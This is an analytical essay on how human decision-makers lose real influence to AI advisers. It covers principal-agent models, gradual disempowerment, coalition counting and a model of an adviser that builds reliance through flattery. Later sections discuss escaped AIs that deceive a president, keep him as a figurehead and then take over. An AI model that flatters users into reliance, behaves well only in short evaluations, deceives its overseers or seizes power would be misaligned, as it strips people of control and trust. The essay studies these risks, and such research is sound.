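Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission wrote that it would have been a minor incident without human failures, although its report also described systemic problems at the plant. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but she points out that other people had made their mistakes more likely. Designers had built a control room that gave misleading information, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the blocked pipe.

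The operators had the authority to turn off the pumps, and the pumps responded to the controls. They could therefore change the outcome, but not in the direction they intended, because their instruments gave them a false picture of the reactor. An outside observer could easily mistake this for real influence, since the operators were visibly running the equipment.

The threat of blame may make people check more carefully, but it helps only if they can find out what is wrong. Aghion and Tirole find that a principal supervises more when she has more at stake. The operators, however, had no working gauge, and blame would not have given them one. The threat may also do harm if it lets designers and managers avoid their share of the blame.

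Operators don't always get the blame, either. In the mid-1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish explains that by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely publicized accidents. The back-pay error would come to light slowly, through complaints and audits, so the head of the benefit agency might escape blame for it.

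### Ministers who get their way

Experts do not always win, since some elected ministers do master their officials. Weber called the power of a fully developed bureaucracy "overtowering" under normal conditions, but he also described how rulers resist it. A constitutional king often had more influence over his administration than an absolute one, because he learned from public criticism what his officials would not tell him. Rulers could also replace difficult officials, since others were always waiting for promotion, and few officials could afford to lose their jobs.

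In the model, a minister might also prevail for two other reasons. She may already know the subject from experience, so she doesn't have to work hard to be informed. Or she may suspect that her officials' aims differ from hers, which gives her good reason to read the files closely. But the head of the agency has no reason to distrust an AI adviser that has performed well for six years, and she may have been appointed long after anyone there assessed claims by hand.

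An AI adviser might be easier to replace than an official. Dismissal is no threat to the system, but the firm that sells it could lose the contract to a competitor. This gives the head some leverage when the system fails, but only once she knows that something is wrong.

### Asking a second expert

Rulers also set experts against one another. Weber describes councils in which a king considered written opinions from the responsible experts, then the views of the other members, before deciding. The king used the experts' knowledge while keeping any one of them from dominating him.

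The agency could run a second adviser from another firm. If each adviser made a serious error in one week out of twenty, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only one week out of four hundred. When the two lists differed sharply, the head would know that something was wrong without reading any files, but she still wouldn't know which list to sign. And the errors might not be independent, because both advisers could misread the new wage reports in the same way.

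Weber thought that councils of this kind disappeared when governments needed quick and unambiguous decisions. A second AI adviser could produce its list as fast as the first, so time is less of an obstacle to getting another opinion than it was for Frederick. Settling a disagreement between the two advisers is the slow part, and it takes somebody who understands the claims.

Such people may be closer than the head thinks. Weber believed that private businesses were the only group that knew more than the bureaucracy in their own field, because they lost money when they made mistakes and officials rarely did. Refused tenants are in a similar position. They know that last month's back-pay was not a regular wage, and they suffer if the agency gets it wrong. But they lack the money and lawyers that made businesses hard to ignore. An appeals process that sent a sample of their complaints to a human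 reader would make some use of what they know.

### If she sees the failure coming

The poor outcomes in the right-hand column of the table occur only if the principal's effort stays where it was. If she learned at once that *α* had dropped to zero and could go straight back to studying the options, her best effort would be 1 and her payoff 0.5*B*, however good the agent had been. An excellent agent does lasting damage only if she doesn't notice the failure or has lost the ability to do the work.

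She might also expect a failure without knowing when it will come. If she believes there is a 5% chance each time that the agent's proposals have become worthless, her best effort with the excellent agent rises only from about 0.10 to 0.14. The worst outcome is that she gains nothing, which isn't worth working hard to avoid.

The answer changes if approving a failed agent's proposal does serious harm. Aghion and Tirole argue that a principal has reason to keep the formal right to decide because an agent might sometimes impose very bad decisions. Suppose a failed agent's proposal does the principal ten times as much harm as her best project does good. If she puts the chance of failure at 5%, her optimal effort with the excellent agent is 0.62, not far below her optimal effort with the mediocre one. At 1%, it is only 0.20. A head who has signed good lists for six years could easily think 1%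 was a cautious estimate.

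## The view that influence is lost before the failure

Some more recent writers think that even someone who sees a failure coming may prepare too late, because an adviser that works well can remove most of a person's influence before anything goes wrong. If they are right, the head of the benefit agency loses her influence during the six years when the lists are accurate and nobody has much reason to complain, and she discovers the loss when the system fails.

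### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of small improvements in AI, even if no AI ever tries to take power. They call this process "gradual disempowerment".

The argument starts from the reasons why institutions serve people. One is explicit control, since voters can remove a government and customers can stop buying. Another is that institutions have always needed people to do their work, which tends to keep them roughly in line with what people want. If the ministry cut off tenants who were in hospital on the day their claim was due, case officers who had to apply that rule would probably complain, look for exceptions or leave. The ministry would have to take some notice because it couldn't pay benefits without them. The AI adviser just applies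 the rule, so the tenants lose the protection of that pressure even though they can still vote.

Losing influence in one area can also worsen losses in others. Kulveit and colleagues point out that economic power shapes culture and political decisions, which in turn affect the economy. A company that no longer needs many employees, for example, has less reason to care what they think and more money to spend on lobbying.

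La Boétie told people that their ruler needed them. Kulveit and colleagues agree that institutions have needed people, but expect that need to keep shrinking. Forethought's coup scenarios rest on a similar idea, but they involve someone who wants power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process with no plotter to stop, since each ministry and company may only be trying to do its job more cheaply.

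Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in post-AGI governance*, argues that governments won't notice and respond to this loss of influence, because they deal with visible crises before invisible structural risks. A late benefit payment gets a minister's attention the same day, but a ministry's loss of the people who understand housing benefit may go unnoticed if it takes ten years. Sahoo's scenario is set around 2049, so it is speculative.

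These writers also claim that the loss could be irreversible, which is much harder to show than dependence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost effective influence and will never have a realistic way to get it back. Relying on AI or temporarily handing over decisions doesn't meet that standard. An agency head with no competent clerks has very little influence today, but she isn't permanently disempowered if she could train new ones within a year. Kulveit and colleagues argue in a position paper that a permanent loss could happen, but they don't establish how close any institution is to one.

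### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make the erosion measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make collective decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a decision, and it is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

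On the ministry's technology board, for example, any three of the five members are a majority, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Suppose the ministry replaces the human members with AI systems, one seat at a time.

Coleman's 1968 RAND paper, *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, works out a voting body's power to act by examining every possible subset of its voters and counting each once. As a further measure, the last column below uses that kind of counting for the human members. It gives the number of possible sets of human "yes" votes that would suspend the adviser if every AI member voted against.

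| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed minimal coalitions | All-AI minimal coalitions | Sets of human votes that suspend the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16 of 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 5 of 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 of 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 of 4 |

With two AI seats, the humans still have a majority but must all agree to overrule the AIs. With three AI seats, the AIs can decide anything they agree on. The number of minimal winning coalitions stays at ten, each with three members, so the change shows only in who belongs to them.

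Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. A second pathway is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If the ministry abolished two of the five seats and added no AIs, any two of the three remaining members could decide, and the number of minimal coalitions would fall from ten to three.

The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which an AI shapes the options that reach the people who vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the research, Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. An AI may not even need to leave anything out. Suppose all five board members are human and must choose between keeping the adviser, buying a rival system and hiring clerks:

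- two members prefer keeping it, then the rival, then clerks;
- two prefer the rival, then clerks, then keeping it;
- one prefers clerks, then keeping it, then the rival.

A majority prefers keeping the adviser to buying the rival, a larger majority prefers the rival to clerks, and a majority prefers clerks to keeping the adviser. If the board votes on two options at a time and everyone votes for the one they prefer, the option left until the final vote always wins. An AI that only set the order of the votes could therefore pick the result, even though every minimal coalition would still be entirely human.

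The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be a human dictator or a group of AIs, so the end state amounts to human disempowerment only if the coalition leaves out nearly everybody. The mathematics alone doesn't make the end state permanent, because the coalition could decide to share its power. In the interview, Boudreaux gives practical reasons why people might not get power back. The AIs would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complicated. These reasons are plausible, but they are predictions about AIs and institutions that counting coalitions can't confirm.

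Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, tests of how AI systems affect who decides, and long-term tracking of who belongs to decisive coalitions. They also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise. This last recommendation is the most relevant to failures. A participation rule might be quite weak by comparison. For example, a rule requiring a human in every deciding majority would allow two AI seats on the board, and one human could then side with the AIs to block a suspension.

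Few institutions collect the information these measurements need. A list of board members is easy to get, but it doesn't show how they decide. If three of a board's five human members always vote as the same adviser recommends, the adviser controls the board, but the list still shows five humans. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. Override rates are easy to misread, though, because a head with an excellent adviser should rarely overrule it. Boudreaux and Moon are now developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

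### An adviser that can only talk

A person can also lose influence while keeping her full right to decide. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only send messages and has no vote or access to equipment. AI safety researchers have long discussed "boxing" an AI in this way, on the theory that people can always ignore what it tells them. Oberman answers that being free to ignore one message doesn't guarantee much over a long relationship, because people come to rely on the adviser.

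The model runs in rounds. In each round, the person does what the adviser directs with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes as follows:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t)).

Here η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε(t) slows the growth as reliance approaches its maximum of 1.

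If the agency head starts with no reliance, η is 0.1 and δ is 0, her reliance is 0.10 after one round, 0.19 after two and 0.27 after three. It passes one half in the seventh round and is about 0.81 after sixteen. If each round is a week, she goes from independence to following the adviser four times out of five in less than four months, without a sudden jump. If reliance also fades by 5% a round, it reaches 0.62 after sixteen rounds and eventually levels off at two-thirds.

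Majority voting can make this worse. If all five board members follow the adviser four times out of five, independently of one another, at least three of them will follow it in about 94% of votes. If they each follow it one time in five, that figure is about 6%. Majority voting can therefore protect a board from its adviser when members rarely follow the advice, but not when they usually do.

Oberman defines a person's power as what she can guarantee whatever the adviser says. For a goal *u*, a situation *x* and reliance ε, he writes

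*W*ᵤ(*x*, ε) = max over π of min over σ of *V*ᵤ.

*V*ᵤ measures how well a person achieves the goal *u*, with later rounds counting for less. The calculation assumes that she picks her best plan π and that the adviser then picks the messages σ that are worst for her. Oberman repeats it for every possible goal, so the measure doesn't depend on a guess about what people generally want. In his simplest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth nothing, and the adviser can steer her to the easy one. She can guarantee an average of only 1 − ε a round, where ε is her reliance, so she can guarantee only 0.19 when her reliance is 0.81.

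This definition follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, on which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her at will, even if they never do. For example, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Similarly, suppose the adviser always tells the person to do the hard task, which she would have chosen anyway. She gets the full value every round, but can guarantee only 0.19, because she couldn't resist if the advice changed.

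The definition suits the question of what people can do after a failure, because a failure is one way the advice could change. But it assumes the worst possible failure. The benefit adviser makes mistakes about back-pay and is right about most other claims, so the head would lose much less than in Oberman's worst case.

Oberman proves that greater reliance never increases what a person can guarantee. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything she might have done herself, which is reasonable for a chatbot. It also assumes that the plan she follows when she doesn't defer does not depend on what the adviser says. The proof does not show that real people's reliance follows his equation, which he calls a caricature.

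### When building reliance pays

In the economic model of formal and real authority, the boss chose how much to check. In Oberman's model, the adviser can influence that choice and may have a reason to. Its reward is the user's approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or "cultivate" reliance with a flattering message that is slightly less useful. Cultivating lowers its approval in that round by *c*, but people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate it more highly, so each unit of reliance earns it an extra α of approval in every later round. The discount factor γ is the weight the adviser gives to approval in the next round relative to the current one.

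Oberman gives an example in which α is 1, *c* is 0.1, γ is 0.95 and η is only 0.01, a tenth of the rate in the run above. Cultivating in the first round costs 0.1 and raises reliance by 0.01, so it earns 0.01 in each later round. In a fifteen-round session, those gains total about 0.097 after discounting, just under the cost. A sixteenth round raises the total to about 0.102. The adviser therefore does best never to cultivate in a fifteen-round session, but to cultivate in a sixteen-round one.

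Over sixteen rounds, the adviser cultivates once, and reliance rises to only 1%. But if the relationship has no end, the same adviser cultivates for 64 rounds, until the person follows it nearly half the time. With γ at 0.99, it doesn't stop until reliance is about 90%. Someone testing it in short sessions would see only helpful answers, so Oberman argues that evaluations should consider how long people will use a system as well as how the model behaves.

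These results depend heavily on the assumption that reliant users give more approval. Without it, the adviser gains nothing from cultivating reliance. Oberman builds this assumption into the model rather than measuring it. He cites research that finds measurable deference among chatbot users, but his own numbers are illustrative. An adviser whose only objective was approval for its current reply would also never cultivate reliance in this model.

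The model's assumption that flattery lowers users' approval of the adviser may also be too optimistic. If users like flattery immediately, *c* is zero or less, and cultivating benefits the adviser however little it cares about the future. A fifteen-round session would then not be safe.

### Which safeguards hold

Oberman's results count against checking an adviser only at launch. An inspector might correctly certify that a user hardly relies on the adviser yet, so that no single message can change her behaviour much, but this would not show how much she will rely on it a year later. In his example, a patient enough adviser can eventually push her loss above any level short of total without sending a message that breaks the rule. Asking users whether they approve of the adviser doesn't help either, since the adviser is trying to raise their approval.

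A limit on reliance works better if the adviser and its user can't change it. The ministry could choose a fifth of weeks at random and require clerks to decide those weeks' claims before anyone opens the adviser's list. That would keep reliance at or below 0.8 however persuasive the adviser became. In Oberman's simplest example, the person would always keep at least a fifth of the value she could get alone.

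His general guarantee is much weaker. Capping how often people follow the adviser at ε̄ limits the loss to ε̄/(1 − γ)², but no one can lose more than 1/(1 − γ) anyway. When γ is 0.95, the bound is therefore informative only if people follow the adviser less than 5% of the time, and few agencies would pay for an adviser they used so little. The bound is weak because one bad step can spoil every later round.

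Another safeguard is to reset the relationship often, for example by wiping the adviser's memory. If the sessions are short enough, the adviser has no time to benefit from building reliance, so it doesn't try to build it. But a reset does not limit how much the person relies on the adviser within a session, and someone who already trusts the adviser may still trust it after its memory is wiped. Oberman therefore treats caps and resets as serving different purposes.

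Neither can undo harm that has already happened. He shows this with a world that has a good state and a bad state, where nobody can leave the bad one. For tenants, the bad state might be eviction. If reliance is capped at 5% and the adviser always steers towards the bad state, the chance of still being in the good state falls below half after fourteen rounds.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose changing the adviser's goal instead, so that the AI tries to increase a measure of human power across people and over time. They design the measure to reward following orders, accepting correction and avoiding irreversible changes. If this worked, it would remove the motive to cultivate, but people would then depend on the AI having the right goal, and Oberman's guarantee is meant to avoid that dependence.

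### What the adviser's model leaves out

Oberman assumes that the person's goals stay the same. If the adviser gradually changed what she wanted, as Winner feared technology might, she could follow her new goals freely and no loss would appear in the model. He leaves that problem to future work.

He also assumes that she stays as capable as she was at the start. In practice her skills may fade through disuse, and he says neither caps nor resets would prevent this. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model skill and delegation together. They assume that learning takes both practice and existing ability, and that people forget what they don't use. They find a critical threshold for losing capability.

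Knowledge can also disappear from a whole community. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that good decisions need both shared general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, people who get good answers from AI have less reason to learn, and their learning builds the shared knowledge. For example, a clerk who works out a difficult claim might explain it to her colleagues, but she has nothing to explain if she looked up the adviser's answer. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI can do more harm than good. The model also has a tipping point in the level of shared knowledge. These results come from a model and don't show that any profession has reached such a point.

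These omissions probably make Oberman's model too optimistic, but another makes it too pessimistic. When the person in his model doesn't defer, she ignores the advice completely. A real driver might see an odd suggested turn, guess that there is traffic ahead and find a different route. The agency head might see that refusals had doubled and reopen the files. Oberman acknowledges that a person who can learn from the messages can guarantee at least as much as his model allows. It is an open question whether her power still falls steadily as her reliance grows.

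His main results on how far the adviser will go also assume that reliance never fades once built. He has calculated the effect of fading for only four sets of numbers, and the adviser's long-run influence was lower in each. If reliance faded by 5% a round, it would halve within fourteen rounds after cultivation stopped. The loss of influence would be real but temporary, unless she had also lost her skills or the adviser had already done lasting damage.

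The theorems concern one person and one adviser. Oberman says they do not extend to society as a whole, partly because the people who enforce a cap may use the same advisers as everyone else. If the ministry asks its own AI whether the clerks' weeks are still worth the money, the cap depends on what it is supposed to limit.

### How much influence people had to begin with

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that societal systems are "fairly aligned" with human preferences. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, disputes this. It cites a 2014 study of 1,779 American policy issues between 1981 and 2002, in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that the majority generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites or organised interests. The essay also argues that, years before today's AI, changes to American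 education policy weakened the system that warned officials about failing schools.

The essay is by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, who presents it as a synthesis and invites criticism. Its evidence is mostly American. It doesn't refute the main argument, because Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't think existing systems are just or fully satisfy people's preferences. Their argument requires only that these systems are partly aligned with those preferences and that AI could reduce that alignment. The starting point still matters for measuring the effect. If refused tenants never had much say over housing benefit, the adviser can't have taken it from them, and a study that compares today's agency with an idealised one would blame AI for too much. The essay draws the more worrying conclusion that weak institutions will become dependent on AI faster and be less able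 to recover.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's post of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that this kind of failure is plausible if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its designers intend, and worries more about people using AI to seize power. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) offers one reply, arguing that AI systems can reduce people's agency even when the systems do what their users intend, and that developers should make preserving agency a separate aim.

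Oberman's results partly support both sides. An adviser that cared about the head's goals rather than her approval would lose its reason to make her rely on it, so better alignment would help. But if she came to rely on it anyway, she could guarantee less, however good its intentions. That loss would not harm her while the adviser worked as intended, but it would matter a great deal if the adviser later failed.

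## The view that an escaped AI's partners matter only while it needs them

An AI that has escaped control may still have a use for a person in office, who can do things it can't. Suppose a defence minister makes himself president with the help of an AI system that plans his coup, flies the drones that surround parliament, and later drafts his decrees. He believes it obeys him, but its aim is to have as many data centres as possible. It helped him because a president can seize land and sign contracts with foreign governments, which it can't yet do itself. The AI escaped before the coup began, though nothing has happened that he would call a failure.

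The AI builds a motorway when he orders one, which makes him appear to have real influence. It does so because it doesn't care about motorways either way, or because they keep him content. If he ordered it to close the data centres, it might refuse or pretend to obey. On this view, he matters only while he is useful, and that ends when the AI can get land and contracts without him.

### If the AI hands power back

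Readers discussed a similar case in comments on Forethought's April 2025 post announcing its report on AI-enabled coups. One suggested that a human takeover might be good news if it was a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and made an AI takeover less likely by ending the race to build AI. Finnveden, a co-author of the report who works at Redwood Research, partly agreed. He thought a successful coup would end the race within that country. He also thought it would suggest that alignment was working, because the AIs could have kept the country but "handed the power right back to that person".

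His reasoning was that a coup gives disloyal AIs an unusually good opportunity. To seize power, the plotter has to trust them, and he can't easily use people to control them because most people oppose what he is doing. AIs that pass up such an opportunity were probably never going to take over.

Another commenter doubted that the evidence was so strong, because a misaligned AI that had found people convenient for taking over the United States might well still find them convenient while it gathered more power. The commenter also expected the race between countries to continue. They thought a coup would be a bad sign about alignment, because better security and alignment audits would have helped prevent it, and a world that had failed to prevent it had probably neglected basic alignment work too.

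Finnveden answered that a country with a big lead could also end the international race, but conceded that this wouldn't hold if the race was very tight. On the other point he wrote, "Yeah, I suppose", and raised the case of a leader who thinks he is in charge while AIs that are almost certain to win eventually use him because he is convenient in international politics. If that counts as an AI takeover, he said, his argument holds, because a real human takeover would still be a good sign. If it counts as a human takeover, an AI takeover is likely to follow and the argument fails. Elsewhere, in a discussion collected in *All of Lukas Finnveden's Comments + Replies*, he suggested that AIs could take over by manipulating people who think the AIs are helping them, as long as the AIs end up with the power.

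Much of the disagreement is about how likely a misaligned AI would be to keep the leader in place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI has a 50% chance of being loyal before the coup, and that a loyal AI always hands power back. If a disloyal AI would hand power back 10% of the time, seeing the AI do it raises the probability that it is loyal to about 91%. If a disloyal AI would do it 80% of the time, because presidents are so useful, the probability rises only to about 56%.

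The president can't learn much more by testing the AI. While it needs him, it has a reason to obey even orders it dislikes, so he can infer little from its obedience. He could learn a great deal by testing it once it no longer needs him, but by then he could do nothing about a refusal.

A misaligned AI might also look for a partner like him. Another comment under Forethought's post describes "divide and rule", in which the AI gains influence by offering greedy people more power. The commenter believed that the conquistadors had done something similar. A plotter may make this easier by training AIs to hide their loyalties and cheat in alignment audits, or by carrying out an AI's plans that he doesn't fully understand and nobody independent has checked. He does these things to deceive other people, but they also make it harder for him to find out that the AI is deceiving him.

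### The leaders in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, portrays leaders in this position. In its "race" ending, researchers at an American company find evidence that their newest AI, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of executives and officials narrowly votes to keep using it because they fear that China will catch up. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims.

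The committee and the president stay in place. The new AI briefs them and wins their trust, and its advice is so good that they give it more and more to do. They let it spread through the economy and the armed forces and run zones full of robot factories. When the arms race with China becomes dangerous, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a settlement in which one jointly designed AI replaces them both. The leaders take this for a peace agreement, but it is in fact a deal between the AIs. In 2030 the new AI finds that people are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

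The leaders keep their offices for more than two years after they lose control. They are useful to the AI during that time because building its factories would have been much harder under a hostile government. But the scenario can only illustrate the view, because what the AI wants and when it stops needing people are assumptions written into the story.

In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a chief executive wins instead. He secretly orders an AI to make his company's future systems loyal to him. The government then sets up an oversight committee that includes him, and the other members think they share control of the AI. The American president keeps legal authority but has no real power, like a Japanese emperor under a shogun. Chinese diplomats settle matters with the chief executive before the two countries' leaders shake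 hands on the result.

In that story the AI is loyal to the chief executive. But the AI Futures Project notes that events would look "basically identical from the outside" if the AI were exploiting him and later turned on him. His plot depends on an AI's goals being hard to check, and he can't check them either. He would need to be unreasonably confident to go ahead, and the AI Futures Project hopes this might deter people from trying.

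### Why promises may not last

Suppose the president discovers the AI's real aim while it still needs him. He might offer to keep signing its contracts if it lets him govern for life. But he knows the AI will have a reason to break the agreement once it no longer needs him. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon used it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to help explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. A country that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but it can't guarantee that it will do so, and its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, while the rival still has a good chance of winning.

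Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson applied the idea to politics within countries in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). An elite that fears a revolution can promise to share its wealth, but people can't keep up the threat for ever, and once it passes the elite can stop sharing. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites sometimes extend the vote because it gives people power that outlasts the threat. By the same reasoning, the president should ask the AI for something that keeps him strong, such as sole control of its electricity supply, rather than for a palace.

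Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) argues that a dictator's allies get a share of power because they can credibly threaten to remove him. Svolik found that insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The dictator therefore has a reason to build up his own power at his allies' expense. If he gains enough, they can no longer threaten him, and he alone decides what they get.

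In the president's case, the AI is in the dictator's position and he is the ally. Suppose they have 100 units to share. The president can revolt by cutting off the AI's electricity, which wins him everything with probability *p* but uses up 10 units of his own whether or not it works. Revolt is therefore worth 100*p* − 10 to him, and he shouldn't settle for less. He can demand 40 units if *p* is 0.5, but none if *p* is 0.1.

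If he sees that *p*, his chance of winning a revolt, is about to fall, he may do better to revolt at once. Suppose there is 100 to share in each of three years, and whoever wins a revolt keeps everything from then on. *p* is 0.5 in the first year and 0.1 afterwards.

- If he revolts in the first year, he can expect 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140.
- If he waits, the AI can give him at most 100 in the first year. A revolt in the second year would be worth only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10, so he can't count on more than 10 after that. The total is 110.

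He should therefore revolt, even if the AI offers him everything in the first year and promises him half of everything later. If there were only two years to share, a revolt in the first would be worth 90 to him, and the AI could prevent it by giving him that much immediately.

The AI would also benefit from a promise it couldn't break. In a first-year revolt, it can expect at most 150 of the 300. If the president's chance of winning stayed at 0.5, he would accept 140 over the three years, leaving the AI 160. So the AI might willingly give him an off-switch that it could never disable, if anyone could build one.

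These calculations assume that the president knows how *p* is changing. The dictator's allies in Svolik's model often don't know this, because they see only part of what the dictator does. Svolik argues that councils, parties and legislatures can make power-sharing more stable, partly because they give allies regular information about the dictator's actions. The president gets his information from the AI, which can hide its growing strength from him. He may not realise that he has anyone to revolt against.

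### The last Merovingian kings

The Merovingian family ruled the Franks, whose lands included much of modern France and western Germany, from the fifth century. By the late seventh century, most of the kings' power had passed to the mayors of the palace, officials who had originally run the royal household. One of these mayors, Pippin of Herstal, defeated his rivals at the battle of Tertry in 687. His family dominated the kingdom from then on, but kept a Merovingian on the throne for most of the next six decades.

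Einhard, who wrote a life of Charlemagne in the early ninth century, described what these kings had left. The king sat on his throne with long hair and a beard, and gave ambassadors the answers he had been told to give. He owned one modest estate and travelled by ox-cart.

The mayors still needed a king because the Frankish nobles expected one from the old family. In the mid-seventh century, the mayor Grimoald apparently put his own son on one of the Frankish thrones, and his enemies later killed him. When Theuderic IV died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel was strong enough to leave the throne empty. After Charles died, his sons faced revolts, and in 743 they made another Merovingian, Childeric III, king.

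One of those sons, Pippin the Short, then sent envoys to ask Pope Zachary whether it was right for the Franks to have kings with no power. The pope replied that the man who had the power should be called king. In 751 the Franks made Pippin king, and he had Childeric's long hair cut off and sent him to a monastery.

The mayors needed the kings' name, and the kings lost their throne when the pope's approval replaced it. The kings may have been less helpless than Einhard suggests. He served Pippin's descendants, who had good reason to belittle the family Pippin had replaced. Surviving judgments suggest that Childebert III, who reigned from 694 to 711, sometimes ruled against the mayor's relatives.

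The comparison with an AI fails because the mayors needed people to follow them. A king who did almost nothing was still useful if nobles and soldiers cared who sat on the throne. An AI that could replace those followers with machines, as Forethought fears a human ruler might, would have much less use for a figurehead. Mayors also died and their heirs had to establish themselves again, which is how Childeric got his throne, but an AI's partners might never get a similar chance.

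### Franz von Papen

Franz von Papen lost his position much faster. He was a conservative who had been Germany's chancellor for part of 1932, and he hoped to use Hitler's popular support. In January 1933 he helped persuade President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor, with himself as vice-chancellor. The cabinet had only two other Nazis, and Hindenburg could dismiss Hitler. Papen reportedly told a fellow conservative that within two months they would have pushed Hitler so far into a corner that he would squeal.

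Less than two months later, on 23 March, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's consent or the president's signature. In April, Hermann Göring replaced Papen as head of government in Prussia, by far the largest German state.

Papen criticised the regime on 17 June 1934, in a speech at Marburg that his adviser Edgar Jung had written. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, banned the press from printing it. In the purge that began on 30 June, Hitler's men shot Papen's press chief, Herbert von Bose, at the vice-chancellery, killed Jung and put Papen under house arrest. Papen gave up the vice-chancellorship and agreed to go to Vienna as Hitler's envoy. Hindenburg died on 2 August and Hitler took over his powers.

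In Svolik's terms, Papen's share of power depended on the threat that Hindenburg, backed by the army, would remove Hitler. The threat was credible in January 1933, but nobody carried it out, and Hindenburg died in August 1934. Papen's position was also weak because he relied on allies. He could ask the president to act but couldn't dismiss anyone himself.

The imaginary president thinks the AI is a tool, whereas Papen knew that Hitler was a rival with aims of his own and misjudged which of them would win. Hitler also depended on other people's obedience throughout, so the army might still have removed him in 1934 if its leaders had wanted to. Papen stayed useful enough to get another post, and an AI that no longer needed the president's signature might likewise find him another job, such as calming the public.

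### Whether an AI would keep its word

A commitment problem arises only when one side will break a promise as soon as it benefits from doing so. An AI might keep its promises because of how its developers trained it. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay by Tom Davidson, argues that today's AIs are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people because developers reward them for these traits. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it.

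Davidson accepts that an AI that seizes power is probably worse than the average AI. But he thinks a takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control. They might have had more success in giving it good values. If so, the AI might look after the president long after he stopped being useful to it.

The essay also gives reasons for doubt. Future AIs may be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, and people know much less about what an AI might value than about what other people value. The president also has reason to worry because the AI has already deceived him about its aims, and an AI that would lie to him to gain power might not honor what it told him along the way.

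If the AI kept a promise to obey him, he would have real influence, but only because of the AI's good character. He would be in much the same position as Pettit's slave with a kind master.

An AI without a conscience could still keep its word to protect its reputation. Suppose it could gain 40 by cheating the president, but would lose his cooperation, which is worth 10 a year. If each year there is a probability *q* that it will still need him the next year, his future cooperation is worth 10*q*/(1 − *q*). Keeping its word is worthwhile only if *q* is at least 0.8.

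This works less well if the AI can see an end to the relationship. Finnveden, commenting on repeated games in general, points out that another round must always be likely enough to make cooperation worthwhile. It isn't enough for the players to be unsure how many rounds are left. Suppose the president and the AI both know that the AI's robots will be able to do without him after ten years. The AI would have no reason to keep its word in the tenth year, so he would have no reason to cooperate that year, which removes the AI's reason to keep its word in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. People often cooperate for longer than this predicts, but a capable AI may be better at working it out.

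The AI might also treat the president well to build a reputation that would make other governments willing to work with it. It would lose that reason once it no longer needed any of them.

### Deals made before an escape

In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris suggest bargaining with misaligned AIs that are not yet strong enough to escape and can't be confident of taking over. People could offer such an AI something it values, perhaps delivered years later, if it reveals its aims or does useful work honestly.

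Suppose the AI thinks it has a 20% chance of winning 100 by rebelling and loses nothing if it fails. It should accept any guaranteed amount over 20 instead. If it thinks people will keep their side of the deal only half the time, they have to offer more than 40.

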